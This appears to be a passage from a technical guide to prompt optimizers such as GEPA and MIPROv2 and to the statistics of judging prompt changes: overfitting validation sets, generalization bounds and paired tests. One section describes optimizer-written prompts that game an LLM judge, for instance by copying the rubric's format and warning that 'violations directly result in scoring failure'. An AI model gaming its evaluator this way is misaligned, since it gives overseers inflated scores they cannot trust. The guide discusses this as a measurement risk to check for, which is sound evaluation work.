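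The number of combinations grows quickly with each step. With 10 instructions and 10 sets of examples per step, a one-step assistant has 100 possible combinations and a two-step assistant has 10,000. MIPROv2 tries some of them on small batches of queries, builds a statistical model of which choices tend to score well, and uses it to decide what to try next.

#### Reflection with a pool of candidates

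GEPA, from 2025, also works from failures, but it keeps a pool of prompts that are good at different things. Suppose three prompts have these results on four validation queries:

| Prompt | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| P2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| P3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

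GEPA drops P2 because P1 does at least as well on every query. It keeps P3 because no other prompt gets query 4 right, and P3 may contain a rule that a later prompt can use. An optimizer that kept only the two prompts with the highest averages would drop P3.

GEPA then picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that are best on many queries. It runs that prompt on a small batch of queries. A language model reads the full record of each run and writes a revision. If the revision does better on the batch, GEPA scores it on all the validation queries and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score. One variant, GEPA-MERGE, also combines two prompts from the pool.

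### How much the extra steps add

If GEPA improves a prompt, the improvement could come from reading failures or simply from trying many prompts and keeping the best. Chen separated these possibilities by running the bare procedure as a control on tasks that researchers had used to test GEPA. The tasks were:

- HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several passages
- HoVer, which checks claims against many documents
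- IFBench, which tests exact instruction following
- PUPA, where the assistant must keep private details out of requests to an outside model
- AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, two sets of mathematics problems

The table gives held-out scores for GPT-4.1-mini and the rollouts each method used.

| Task | Starting prompt | Control | GEPA | Control's rollouts | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
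| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 59.00 | 65.00 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 54.67 | 49.67 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.53 | 49.83 | 620 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 94.09 | 90.10 | 920 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 320 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 59.52 | 64.21 | 620 | 1,839 |
| **Average** | **50.20** | **61.14** | **61.14** | **1,761** | **3,936** |

The control and GEPA had identical averages, but the control cost an average of $7.70 per task, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. MIPROv2 averaged 56.85 with as many rollouts as GEPA. On Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the control averaged 62.05 and GEPA 62.46.

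Although the two methods tied on average, GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, where an answer takes several steps of reasoning, and the control did better on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. These results come from a single seed, and another run could change the order on some tasks or break the tie, so they do not show that the two methods are equally good.

The tie also depends on how many rollouts Chen used on HoVer. With 620 rollouts, the control scored only 45.67 there, so Chen reported a longer run that used about as many rollouts as GEPA. With the shorter run, the control's average score would have been 59.6. On the other five tasks, the control averaged 700 rollouts and GEPA about 3,300, so all of the reduction in rollouts came from those tasks.

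Increasing the control's budget to 6,120 rollouts raised its HotpotQA score from 59.00 to 63.67, which suggests that much of GEPA's lead on that task came from its larger budget. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the held-out score.

Validation scores could be much higher than test scores. The control's chosen prompt for IFBench scored 96.7% on the validation queries and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to small validation sets and the luck in picking the highest score, but luck seems too weak to explain this one. If all 20 candidates had a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them would typically score about 67% on 30 queries. The validation queries were probably much easier than the test queries, or of a different kind, in which case the score would have been misleading even if the method of choosing the winner were perfect.

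The control's prompts were also shorter. GEPA's had three to six times as many tokens, and an operator pays for those tokens in every conversation. On PUPA, the control produced a brief general rule about removing private details, while GEPA's prompt listed many exceptions drawn from the runs it had analyzed. Chen argues that those exceptions didn't suit the test queries. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but nobody tested it by removing the exceptions from GEPA's prompt.

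In a separate experiment with an older 7B model, Chen removed reinforcement learning from the StablePrompt optimizer, leaving only generation and selection. Accuracy on text classification stayed within half a point, at about a third of the cost. The full optimizer scored about two points higher on a broad exam and on tasks with free-form answers.

A team with little money for optimization can therefore reasonably start with generate and select. If the remaining failures involve several steps of reasoning, a method that uses the record of each run is more likely to find the step that went wrong. Any of these methods can still find no improvement, as happened in the searches on Yang and Li's strong reasoning model.

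### A coding agent that reads all the logs

GEPA's language model reads a few runs at a time. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) instead gave all the logs to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, with a short request to write instructions that would make the assistant more accurate and efficient. The agent worked through the logs once, without running the assistant again or scoring its own draft.

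The agent's method resembled the manual procedure. It wrote small programs to count failures by category, then read individual runs from the categories that looked worst. In one set of logs, it found that 123 of the assistant's 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact duplicates. In another, it found 16 of 50 runs in which the assistant had made up a detail needed to identify a customer. The agent turned such findings into rules.

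The assistant was GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning turned off. It did household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), customer service for a shop and a telephone company, and spreadsheet editing. The researchers compared the coding agent with GEPA and SkillOpt, first giving every method the same logged tasks, then giving GEPA and SkillOpt extra validation tasks. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

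| Task | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA, same tasks | GEPA, extra tasks | SkillOpt, same tasks | SkillOpt, extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | not run | 68.0 | not run |
| Shop | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Telephone company | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 38.7 | 48.0 |

With the same tasks, the coding agent's instructions raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt, which started from a slightly higher score on ALFWorld. Each set of instructions cost about $1.60. The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the lead over GEPA on the shop tasks is too small to distinguish from a tie. The leads on ALFWorld and the telephone tasks are much larger.

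Singh and colleagues write that their coding agent stays ahead on two of the four benchmarks even when the other optimizers get extra data. But their results show it in first place only on ALFWorld, where they didn't run the others with extra data. Another optimizer beat it on each of the remaining three. SkillOpt matched the coding agent's average gain of 13.2 points on those three but cost about 26 times as much, so the coding agent's clearest advantage is its lower cost.

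GEPA also had a budget of only 120 scored runs, compared with 1,839 to 7,051 in Chen's experiments. In the comparison with equal data, it had to score each promising prompt on up to 50 tasks, so it could fully test only two or three prompts, including the starting one. When the researchers doubled the budget on the telephone tasks, GEPA returned the same prompt, but they don't report doubling it on other tasks.

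They argue that the coding agent won because it could detect patterns across all the logs. This explanation is convincing for duplicate calls and for one telephone problem whose solution required a payment the assistant never made in any logged run, but less so for the made-up customer details. An error in 16 of 50 runs would appear at least once in about 95% of random batches of eight, the smallest batch size SkillOpt used. SkillOpt's model was probably given at least one example of that error, and the harder part may have been recognizing that it mattered.

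A single pass also has no step that would catch a harmful rule. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an optimizer that never selects on a small validation set can't overfit to it. But a team still has to test the new instructions against the old ones before using them. The agent can also learn only about situations that came up in the logs.

### Which edits go with gains

Chen, Singh, Zhang and their colleagues compared whole optimization runs. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual edits instead. They collected about 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from three optimization frameworks, five models and 11 benchmarks, and recorded how much accuracy changed after each edit.

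Their main analysis used the 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant information, and encouragement for the model to check its reasoning. The researchers then tested whether an increase in each feature went with higher or lower accuracy in five groups of tasks, for 60 tests in all. They used the other 17,708 pairs, from TextGrad and GEPA, only as a rough check on the direction of some patterns.

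Eleven of the 60 tests were significant at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about three expected by chance if no edit had any effect. Two remained significant after Gong and Wen applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. In the "sequential reasoning" group, edits that added irrelevant or redundant information were associated with a 6.0-point drop in accuracy relative to other edits. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a relative gain of 6.2 points.

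Both findings are narrower than they sound, because they come from a single puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The evidence about irrelevant information is also inconsistent. When Gong and Wen used the prompt's word count as a proxy for it instead of GPT-4o's ratings, longer prompts went with higher accuracy on the same puzzle. A longer prompt doesn't necessarily contain more irrelevant information, so this neither refutes nor supports the finding. The finding about self-monitoring held up better, because a simple count of words about reasoning gave a result in the same direction.

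A separate set of 15 tests examined particular phrases, and again two results remained significant after correction. Adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with a 10.3-point drop on arithmetic problems, and asking for brevity or simplicity with an 8.3-point drop on logic puzzles. Most of the arithmetic drop came from MultiArith, one of two benchmarks, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K.

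These results are observational because the optimizers chose which edits to make, and their choices may be related to the outcome. An optimizer might add "make sure to" mainly when a prompt is already doing badly. The phrase would then be correlated with poor results even if it had no effect. Optimizers also make several edits at once, which makes the effect of each edit hard to isolate. A call for step-by-step reasoning and a phrase like "make sure to" were added together in 24% of the pairs.

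Gong and Wen tried to reduce the first problem by weighting the edits. They estimated how likely each kind of edit was, given the earlier prompt's length, score, model and benchmark, and gave more weight to the unlikely ones. This makes the prompts with and without a given edit more alike in those respects, but it can't correct for anything they didn't measure, such as the failures the optimizer had just been given.

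In the observational data, edits that asked for step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly lower accuracy on arithmetic, although the association was not statistically significant after correction. But when the researchers ran a small experiment, adding a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt for 25 GSM8K questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 60%. The experiment used a different, smaller model, and the request was clearer than the vague phrases optimizers tend to add, so the two results can both be right. Still, a team that avoided such requests because of the observational data would have missed an edit that more than doubled accuracy in the experiment. To learn whether a phrase helps its own assistant, a team can add it to a randomly chosen half of its candidate prompts and compare the two halves on the same queries.

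## How refinement overfits the test prompts

Whether a team revises a prompt by hand or uses an optimizer, it keeps the wording that scored best on the test queries. That score is usually higher than the wording's accuracy on new queries, even those of the same kind. The wording may have scored well by chance, the team may have tuned it to the same queries over many rounds, or it may suit the judge's biases better than the users' needs. Testing on new queries corrects for chance and reuse, but not for the judge's biases if the same judge scores the new answers.

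### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of its standing instructions, and each would answer 80% of users' queries correctly. The team scores them all on the same 50 queries. The typical chance error in one score is its standard error:

*standard error* = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 points

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winner's score will therefore be about 1.87 × 5.7 = 10.6 points too high, so the team will measure about 91% when its users get 80%.

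The normal distribution is an approximation, because a score on 50 queries moves in steps of 2 points and can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation gives 9.9 points. The approximation gets worse with fewer queries or with accuracy close to 100%.

Independence is less realistic. All 20 wordings face the same queries, and a hard query will defeat most of them. Each wording's error therefore has a part that all the wordings share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all 20 scores together, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the wording's own part inflates the winning score. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

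*expected excess* = 1.87 × *standard error* × √(1 − ρ)

| Queries | Standard error | Excess if independent | Excess if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 10.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

The number of queries matters much more than the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the excess by only about a third, as the factor rises from 1.87 to 2.51. A team can estimate the correlation ρ by checking its logs for how often one wording is right and another is wrong on the same query. If all the wordings are 80% accurate, a ρ of 0.5 means that any two differ in this way on 16% of queries. If they differ on only 8%, ρ is 0.75, and the excess on 50 queries falls to 5.3 points.

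Choosing by score is still worthwhile if some wordings really are better. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the chance errors in their scores do too. The top scorer will then lead the average candidate by about 10.6 points, and half of that lead will be a real difference in accuracy.

Hu and Tang (2026) tested this reasoning in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using models that rewrote their own instructions. They scored each rewrite on hundreds of extra queries to estimate its true effect. When they picked the best of four rewrites using 16 queries, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average of the four held up on other queries, depending on the model and task. Across sets of 8 to 256 queries, the normal model predicted that share with an average error of about 6 percentage points, although its inputs were measured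 in the same runs.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this bias arises whenever someone compares several alternatives on the same labelled data and reports the best score. The bias can therefore occur without any software or training.

### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives an example with a recent model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies of the model acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and each judged whether some evidence supported a claim. A fixed rule combined their verdicts. An optimizer modelled on GEPA then rewrote the three roles' prompts. The table shows how many claims the panel judged correctly.

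| Prompts | Development (24) | Held-out (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Skeptic rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Domain expert rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The two rewrites tied on the development examples and differed by 8.34 points on the held-out ones. The skeptic rewrite was right on ten held-out claims that the other got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If that pattern holds generally, 24 random examples will include two such claims on average and none 12% of the time, so the tie isn't surprising.

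Ji describes this as overfitting hidden by a small development set. That fits the domain-expert rewrite, which gained 4.2 points in development and lost 2.5 on new claims. But the 4.2-point gain came from a single claim, so it was weak evidence of improvement. The drop in score from the development set to the new claims is also a poor measure of overfitting here, because the original prompts, which nobody had tuned on these examples, fell by 9.2 points. The development examples were probably easier.

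The skeptic's gain of 5.83 points is also the best of seven alternatives, this time chosen on the held-out set. Its p-value is 0.016 on its own and about 0.11 after correction for seven comparisons. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. The gain was 5.0 points on a second set of 120 claims, which gives a fairer estimate because it played no part in the choice. The rewritten prompt told the skeptic to treat missing support as a reason to reject a claim instead of abstaining. All seven answers it fixed had been abstentions. A general rule like this is more likely to work on new claims than a detail taken from one example.

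A low score on new queries doesn't prove overfitting either. *MAGE* (2026) reports that a version of GEPA tuned on 30 arithmetic problems scored 34.0% on test problems, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt, and attributes the result to overfitting. But accuracy on the training problems was only 36.7% after the first round. If it stayed near that level, the new prompt did about as badly on the training problems as on the test problems.

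### Can 150 answers separate 52.0% from 49.3%?

If validation scores are unreliable, a team might do better to use its own judgment. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that seems to support this. A language-model agent ran the whole search for a better prompt, including deciding what to test and when to stop. On AIME competition problems, the agent tried 16 candidates, then wrote a new prompt based on what it had learned and submitted it without validating it. This prompt scored 52.0% on the test set, while the candidate with the best validation score got 49.3%. The researchers suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than the validation scores.

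The test is too small to support that conclusion. Its 150 examples are 30 problems that GPT-4.1 mini attempted five times each, and the two prompts produced about 78 and 74 correct answers. Five attempts at the same problem aren't independent, but even if they were, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points, more than twice the observed 2.7. Raising the success rate on a single problem from one in five to five in five would account for the whole difference.

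The same paper has a clearer example of luck in a winning score. On HotpotQA, the agent validated its best candidate a second time, and the score fell by 4.2 points with no change to the prompt. One would expect a drop after choosing the highest of several noisy scores. But rerunning a prompt only removes the luck in the model's answers. If the validation set happens to contain queries that suit the prompt, they will raise its score on every rerun.

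### Reusing the same queries round after round

Most teams edit a prompt, score it, keep what helped, and edit again, rather than choosing once from a fixed list. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that repeating this process adds two problems to the risk that a candidate scores well by luck in any one round. More rounds give more chances to accept a useless change, and each new candidate depends on how earlier ones did on the same queries. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for the number of tests, but they assume that nobody used the test data to create the candidates.

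A prompt can overfit the test queries even if nobody reads them. Suppose a team tries 30 extra sentences, one at a time, and keeps each one that raises the score. The final prompt will contain the sentences that happened to suit those queries, because the team used the scores to choose them.

Hu and Tang measured this overfitting in a study whose hypotheses they fixed in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting banking queries (Banking77) and solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K). In each round, the procedure tested four rewrites and kept the best if it scored higher than the current instructions. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the queries reused for scoring could influence the instructions only through the scores.

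When refinement reused 16 queries, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 queries. In the 16-query Banking77 loops, the score on the reused queries rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A larger set sometimes also led to better instructions. On TREC, the smaller model's held-out gain was 13.7 points with 16 queries and 24.2 with 256, but on GSM8K the larger set made no clear difference.

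They also ran GEPA with newer models, using Qwen3.5-4B for the task and Qwen3.8-27B to rewrite the prompts. The table shows the average gains, in points, when GEPA had 16 validation queries.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on validation queries | Gain on 600 held-out queries |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
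| TREC, already optimized prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, already optimized prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

A gain of 25 points on 16 queries is only four more correct answers. The last two rows are the most relevant to a team with a mature product, because there was little left to improve and nearly all of the reported gain was false. With 256 validation queries, GEPA reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points from the same starting prompts, but the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. These figures concern the scores GEPA uses to choose a prompt, so they don't cast doubt on its published results, which come from separate test sets.

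The excess grows more slowly once a lucky wording is in place, because a new one has to be about as lucky, or actually better, to replace it. When a loop with 16 queries replaced a wording it had already selected, the new wording's gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in the model for fresh queries. A team could also reject real improvements because they can't match a lucky score, but Hu and Tang couldn't establish whether their loops had missed any improvements this way.

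Stricter rules for accepting a change did not solve the problem. On TREC, requiring a statistically significant improvement for each change produced final instructions that scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than those from keeping whichever wording scored better, because the test rejected too many useful changes. It helped more to score the first and last wordings on 64 queries the loop had never used, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This check takes only 128 runs, but an error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a gain of 3 points.

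Sun and colleagues propose a way to reuse one test set safely. The people or software writing new candidates learn only whether each one was accepted or rejected, never its scores. Each decision reveals little about the test set, so the method can count every possible sequence of decisions and divide a fixed allowance for error among them. In 200-round searches for a better classifier of forest types, none of the changes it accepted were false improvements, while other methods had false rates of up to 20.7%.

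The searches used test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, but the method would be very demanding for a small team. With four candidates per round and a 5% overall risk of error, a new wording in the first round would have to fix about ten queries and break none. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, it would have to fix about 27, a gain of 17 percentage points on the workplace assistant's 160 queries.

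A milder version is to give the person or program writing the prompt only the total validation score. Li and colleagues did this with their agent, and report that revealing the results for each example lowered AIME accuracy from 52% to about 50%. The precaution makes sense, but the difference again amounts to only a few answers. Commey recommends adding new examples to the test set periodically, and lists failures on paraphrased test cases as a symptom of overfitting. A team can check for this by rephrasing 20 or 30 of its own test queries.

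### Learning the judge's habits

A judge's score stands in for what users want, and a new prompt wording can raise the score without improving the answers. This can happen when the new wording triggers more of the judge's mistakes. A judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, however, still ranks the wordings correctly, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

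Wahi cites a production system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. After one change to the prompt, the explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A held-out set scored by the same judge would probably have shown a similar jump, because the explanations for new inputs would have used the same vocabulary. In a separate incident, corrupted labels caused correct compliance rules to be removed from a prompt.

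GEPA's success with gpt-6, in Yang and Li's experiments, is a more ambiguous case. The task was financial analysis, and GEPA could read how each failed answer had scored on each part of the rubric. Its final prompt had a section of style rules that reconstructed parts of that rubric, including a summary format with two templates and the exact names of the required metrics. The paper puts the total gain at .14 and attributes about .035 of it to gaming the judge. It also gives a held-out score of .8914 for the new prompt and .7039 for the original, a difference of .1875. An appendix contains the figures that explain the mismatch:

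| Prompt | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Original | .7039 |
| GEPA's prompt, first scoring | .8914 |
| GEPA's prompt, same text scored again | .8441 |
| GEPA's prompt without the style rules | .8092 |

The stated gain, .8441 − .7039 = .1402, uses the second scoring. Removing the style rules lowered the score by .0349, and the researchers credit the remaining .1053 to better task instructions.

They don't explain why the same text scored .0473 lower when they rescored it, a drop larger than both the effect they attribute to gaming and their usual drift of .028 between days. The .035 is a rough estimate because their default held-out set had only 20 examples. It also covers only one section of the prompt, and other sentences could exploit the judge too.

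Whether the style rules count as gaming depends on who needs the format. If readers of these financial summaries need the metrics under those names, GEPA found an unstated requirement, and adding it to the prompt was a real improvement. The score would be the same if only the scoring program required those names, but the gain would then be worthless to users.

A team can read the prompt for suspicious sentences. One of GEPA's rules included the warning "Violations directly result in scoring failure", which has nothing to do with the task of financial analysis. Borrowed vocabulary is harder to spot. A better check is to have a person, or a second judge with a differently written rubric, compare some answers from the old and new prompts, and to hide the results from whoever is revising the prompt.

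### Why short prompts overfit less

Tuned prompts are not necessarily badly overfitted, because a short prompt has little room to store information about individual examples. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. To build a classifier, a program wrote a short description of each category one token at a time. At each step, it tried every token in a vocabulary of about 49,000 and kept the one that gave the fewest training errors.

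Five tokens for each of ten categories can hold at most about 780 bits. Recording the correct category of 50,000 training images would take about 166,000 bits, so the prompts can't store the answers. The researchers tested this by assigning random labels to some training images. Accuracy fell on both the training and test images, which suggests the prompts couldn't fit the false labels.

A generalization bound turns this argument into a guarantee. Take one prompt, fixed in advance, and score it on *n* independent queries. The chance that its true error rate is more than ε above its measured error rate is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). With *N* prompts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most *N* times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

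*true error* ≤ *measured error* + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

This bound holds for all *N* prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so it covers whichever one the team chooses. For 20 wordings and δ = 5%, the margin is 24.5 points with 50 queries and 7.7 points with 500. These margins are larger than the expected excesses of 10.6 and 3.3 points because they also allow for unusually bad luck.

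If the team writes new prompts in response to the scores, *N* has to include every prompt it might have written, which is an enormous number. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use a second bound, from a family called PAC-Bayes, that gives plausible prompts a smaller penalty:

*true error* ≤ *measured error* + √((−ln *P* + ln(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1))

Here *P* is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. A short, natural sentence has a relatively high *P*, so its margin is small. The bound holds no matter how many rounds of editing produced the prompt, as long as the tuning examples didn't influence how the team calculates *P*.

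Madras and colleagues applied the idea to their hate-speech classifier, for which they had only a few hundred examples. They calculated *P* after giving the language model a sentence about the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. The penalty −ln *P* was 17.4 for "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for the long question their optimizer found when accuracy was its only objective. They used a related formula that gives a smaller margin when the measured error is low. The table compares results from both papers.

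| Classifier | Error on tuning examples | Error on test examples | Upper limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of image), full training data | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds), full training data | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per category | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per category | 15.6% | 36.7% | 63.7% |
| Hate speech, "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
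| Hate speech, long question | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% (no information) |

The first two rows support the view that overfitting is little cause for alarm, since an exhaustive search over words barely overfitted when it had plenty of data. The next two show that short prompts can overfit badly when examples are scarce. With 200 images in ten categories, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 13.8%. Most prompt refinement uses even fewer examples. The counting argument doesn't rule out overfitting there, because a five-token sentence can carry 78 bits, more than the 50 needed to record the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions.

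Modern standing instructions are also much longer than these prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the language model gives each one a probability of about 1 in 7, so that −ln *P* is about 2,000. With 500 queries, the PAC-Bayes margin is more than 100 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 100,000 queries. The bound therefore can't rule out overfitting in a long prompt, though this isn't evidence that the prompt has overfitted.

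Long prompts sometimes contain facts about individual examples. Li and colleagues print a prompt that GEPA generated for AIME. It includes 928, the number of valid colourings in a problem about a dodecagon, and 236, the final answer to a problem about a list of integers. These details are useless for other problems. They did no obvious harm, since GEPA's prompts averaged 50.7% on the 30 test problems, compared with 46.0% for the starting prompt. But a team that measured progress on the problems used to refine the prompt would be partly testing whether the model could copy from it.

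The bounds also depend on assumptions that a team may not meet. The tuning queries must be independent draws from the same source as the users' queries, so the bounds don't cover queries from a different source or a change of model. For CLIP, the model must also never have trained on the images used for tuning, which Akinwande and colleagues could not verify. "True error" means error according to the same judge, so a prompt that exploits the judge's flaws can still satisfy the bound.

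The theory suggests preferring short, natural wordings. When Madras and colleagues had their optimizer minimize the bound instead of the tuning error, and calculated *P* with a text about the task, it returned questions with test errors of 11.2% and 10.4%, compared with 14.1% for the long question. The confidence intervals overlap and they used only one dataset, so this is weak evidence of better accuracy. But a short prompt is easier to check for rules that affect only the judge's scores.

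## Measuring whether a new wording is better

A fair test runs both wordings on held-out queries, but much of the work comes before that run.

### Preparing the comparison

1. Draw queries at random from several weeks of real use, including ones that nobody complained about.
2. Remove near-duplicates.
3. Split the queries by user or topic.
4. Fix the metric and the smallest gain that would matter.
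5. Rerun the old wording on the validation set to measure the noise floor.
6. Score both wordings once on the held-out set, on the same day.

If 30 employees ask who Dana's manager is, their 30 questions provide little more evidence than one. The team can keep one copy, record that it stands for 30, and calculate the gain both unweighted and weighted by these counts, since the true gain is an average weighted by how often people ask each question. A random sample will contain few of the rare requests where a mistake would be serious, so these need their own test set and score.

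Splitting by user keeps related queries together, but it doesn't make them independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 0.44 points when the calculation treats every question as independent and 1.34 when it accounts for the shared passages. A team can make the same adjustment for queries from the same user.

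Keeping the metric the same across prompts includes keeping the program that extracts the answers the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a final answer from a model's output on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. This was one model on one task, but few prompt edits have an effect that large.

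The smallest gain that matters depends on how much harm errors do. If the assistant gets 1,000 queries a day and each wrong answer wastes ten minutes, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves 100 minutes a day. That may or may not justify a longer prompt and a round of checks. The team should set the threshold before it sees the scores, because afterwards any gain can look large enough.

Every score also needs a record of the query, the wording and the run it came from, so that two wordings can be compared query by query. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared conditions on 5,000 problem instances without linking the outcomes for the same instance across conditions. The researchers therefore couldn't run a paired test, and they call their finding of equivalence suggestive until someone does.

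### The noise floor

Suppose the team runs its old wording twice on 200 validation queries, and the two runs disagree on 24 of them, or 12%. (The workplace assistant's figures in this section are invented.) The typical difference between the two total scores is then:

√(*share that disagree* / *number of queries*) = √(0.12 / 200) = 2.4 points

About one time in 20, two runs of the old wording will differ by more than 4.8 points, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the difference between runs. If a new wording scores 4 points higher in a single run, the gain could therefore be due to chance.

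Even if a new wording's gain is larger than the variation between reruns, it may not hold on new questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions sampled. Rerunning the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

Some teams try to remove prediction noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless users will get that setting too. The change can alter the average score, and it can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which hides the uncertainty. Setting temperature to zero also doesn't reliably make an assistant more consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega,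 Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models on desktop computer tasks, running each model three times per task. When temperature was set to zero and other sources of randomness in the model's computation were removed, the share of tasks solved all three times rose for two models but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

### A worked paired comparison

The team now scores both wordings on 200 held-out queries:

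| | New wording right | New wording wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old wording right** | 122 | 18 | 140 |
| **Old wording wrong** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76% on *n* = 200 queries. In a paired comparison, only the queries whose result changed carry information about the difference. Here, *b* = 30 queries improved and *c* = 18 got worse.

*gain* = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6 points

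*standard error* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √47.28 / 200 = 3.44 points

*95% interval* = 6 ± 1.96 × 3.44 = −0.7 to 12.7 points

The new wording could therefore be slightly worse than the old one or more than 12 points better. If the team had ignored the pairing and compared 70% with 76% as two separate samples, the interval would have run from −2.7 to 14.7. Pairing narrows the interval because the difficulty that both wordings share cancels out.

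McNemar's test gives a p-value from the same two counts. If the wordings were equally good, each of the 48 changed queries would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The p-value is the chance of then seeing a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18, in either direction, which is about 0.11. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the team hasn't shown that the new wording is better.

It had little chance of showing that with 200 queries. Even if the true gain is exactly 6 points, a test of this size detects it only about 40% of the time. To reach 80%, the team needs:

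*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *share of queries that change* / *gain*² = 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.06² ≈ 520

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the gain quadruples the number of queries needed, so detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 2,100. The team should do this calculation before the comparison, using the validation set to estimate the share of changed queries. If it adds queries only when the first result is disappointing, and stops when the p-value drops below 5%, it will find false gains more than 5% of the time.

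### More runs instead of more queries

Running each wording several times and averaging the scores for each query reduces prediction noise. In the example, the 24% of queries that changed can be divided into two parts. Two runs of the same wording disagree on 12% of queries, so if the new wording is as noisy as the old one, about half of the 0.24 in the formula is prediction noise. With *K* runs of each wording, the requirement becomes:

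*n* = 7.85 × (0.12 + 0.12 / *K*) / 0.06²

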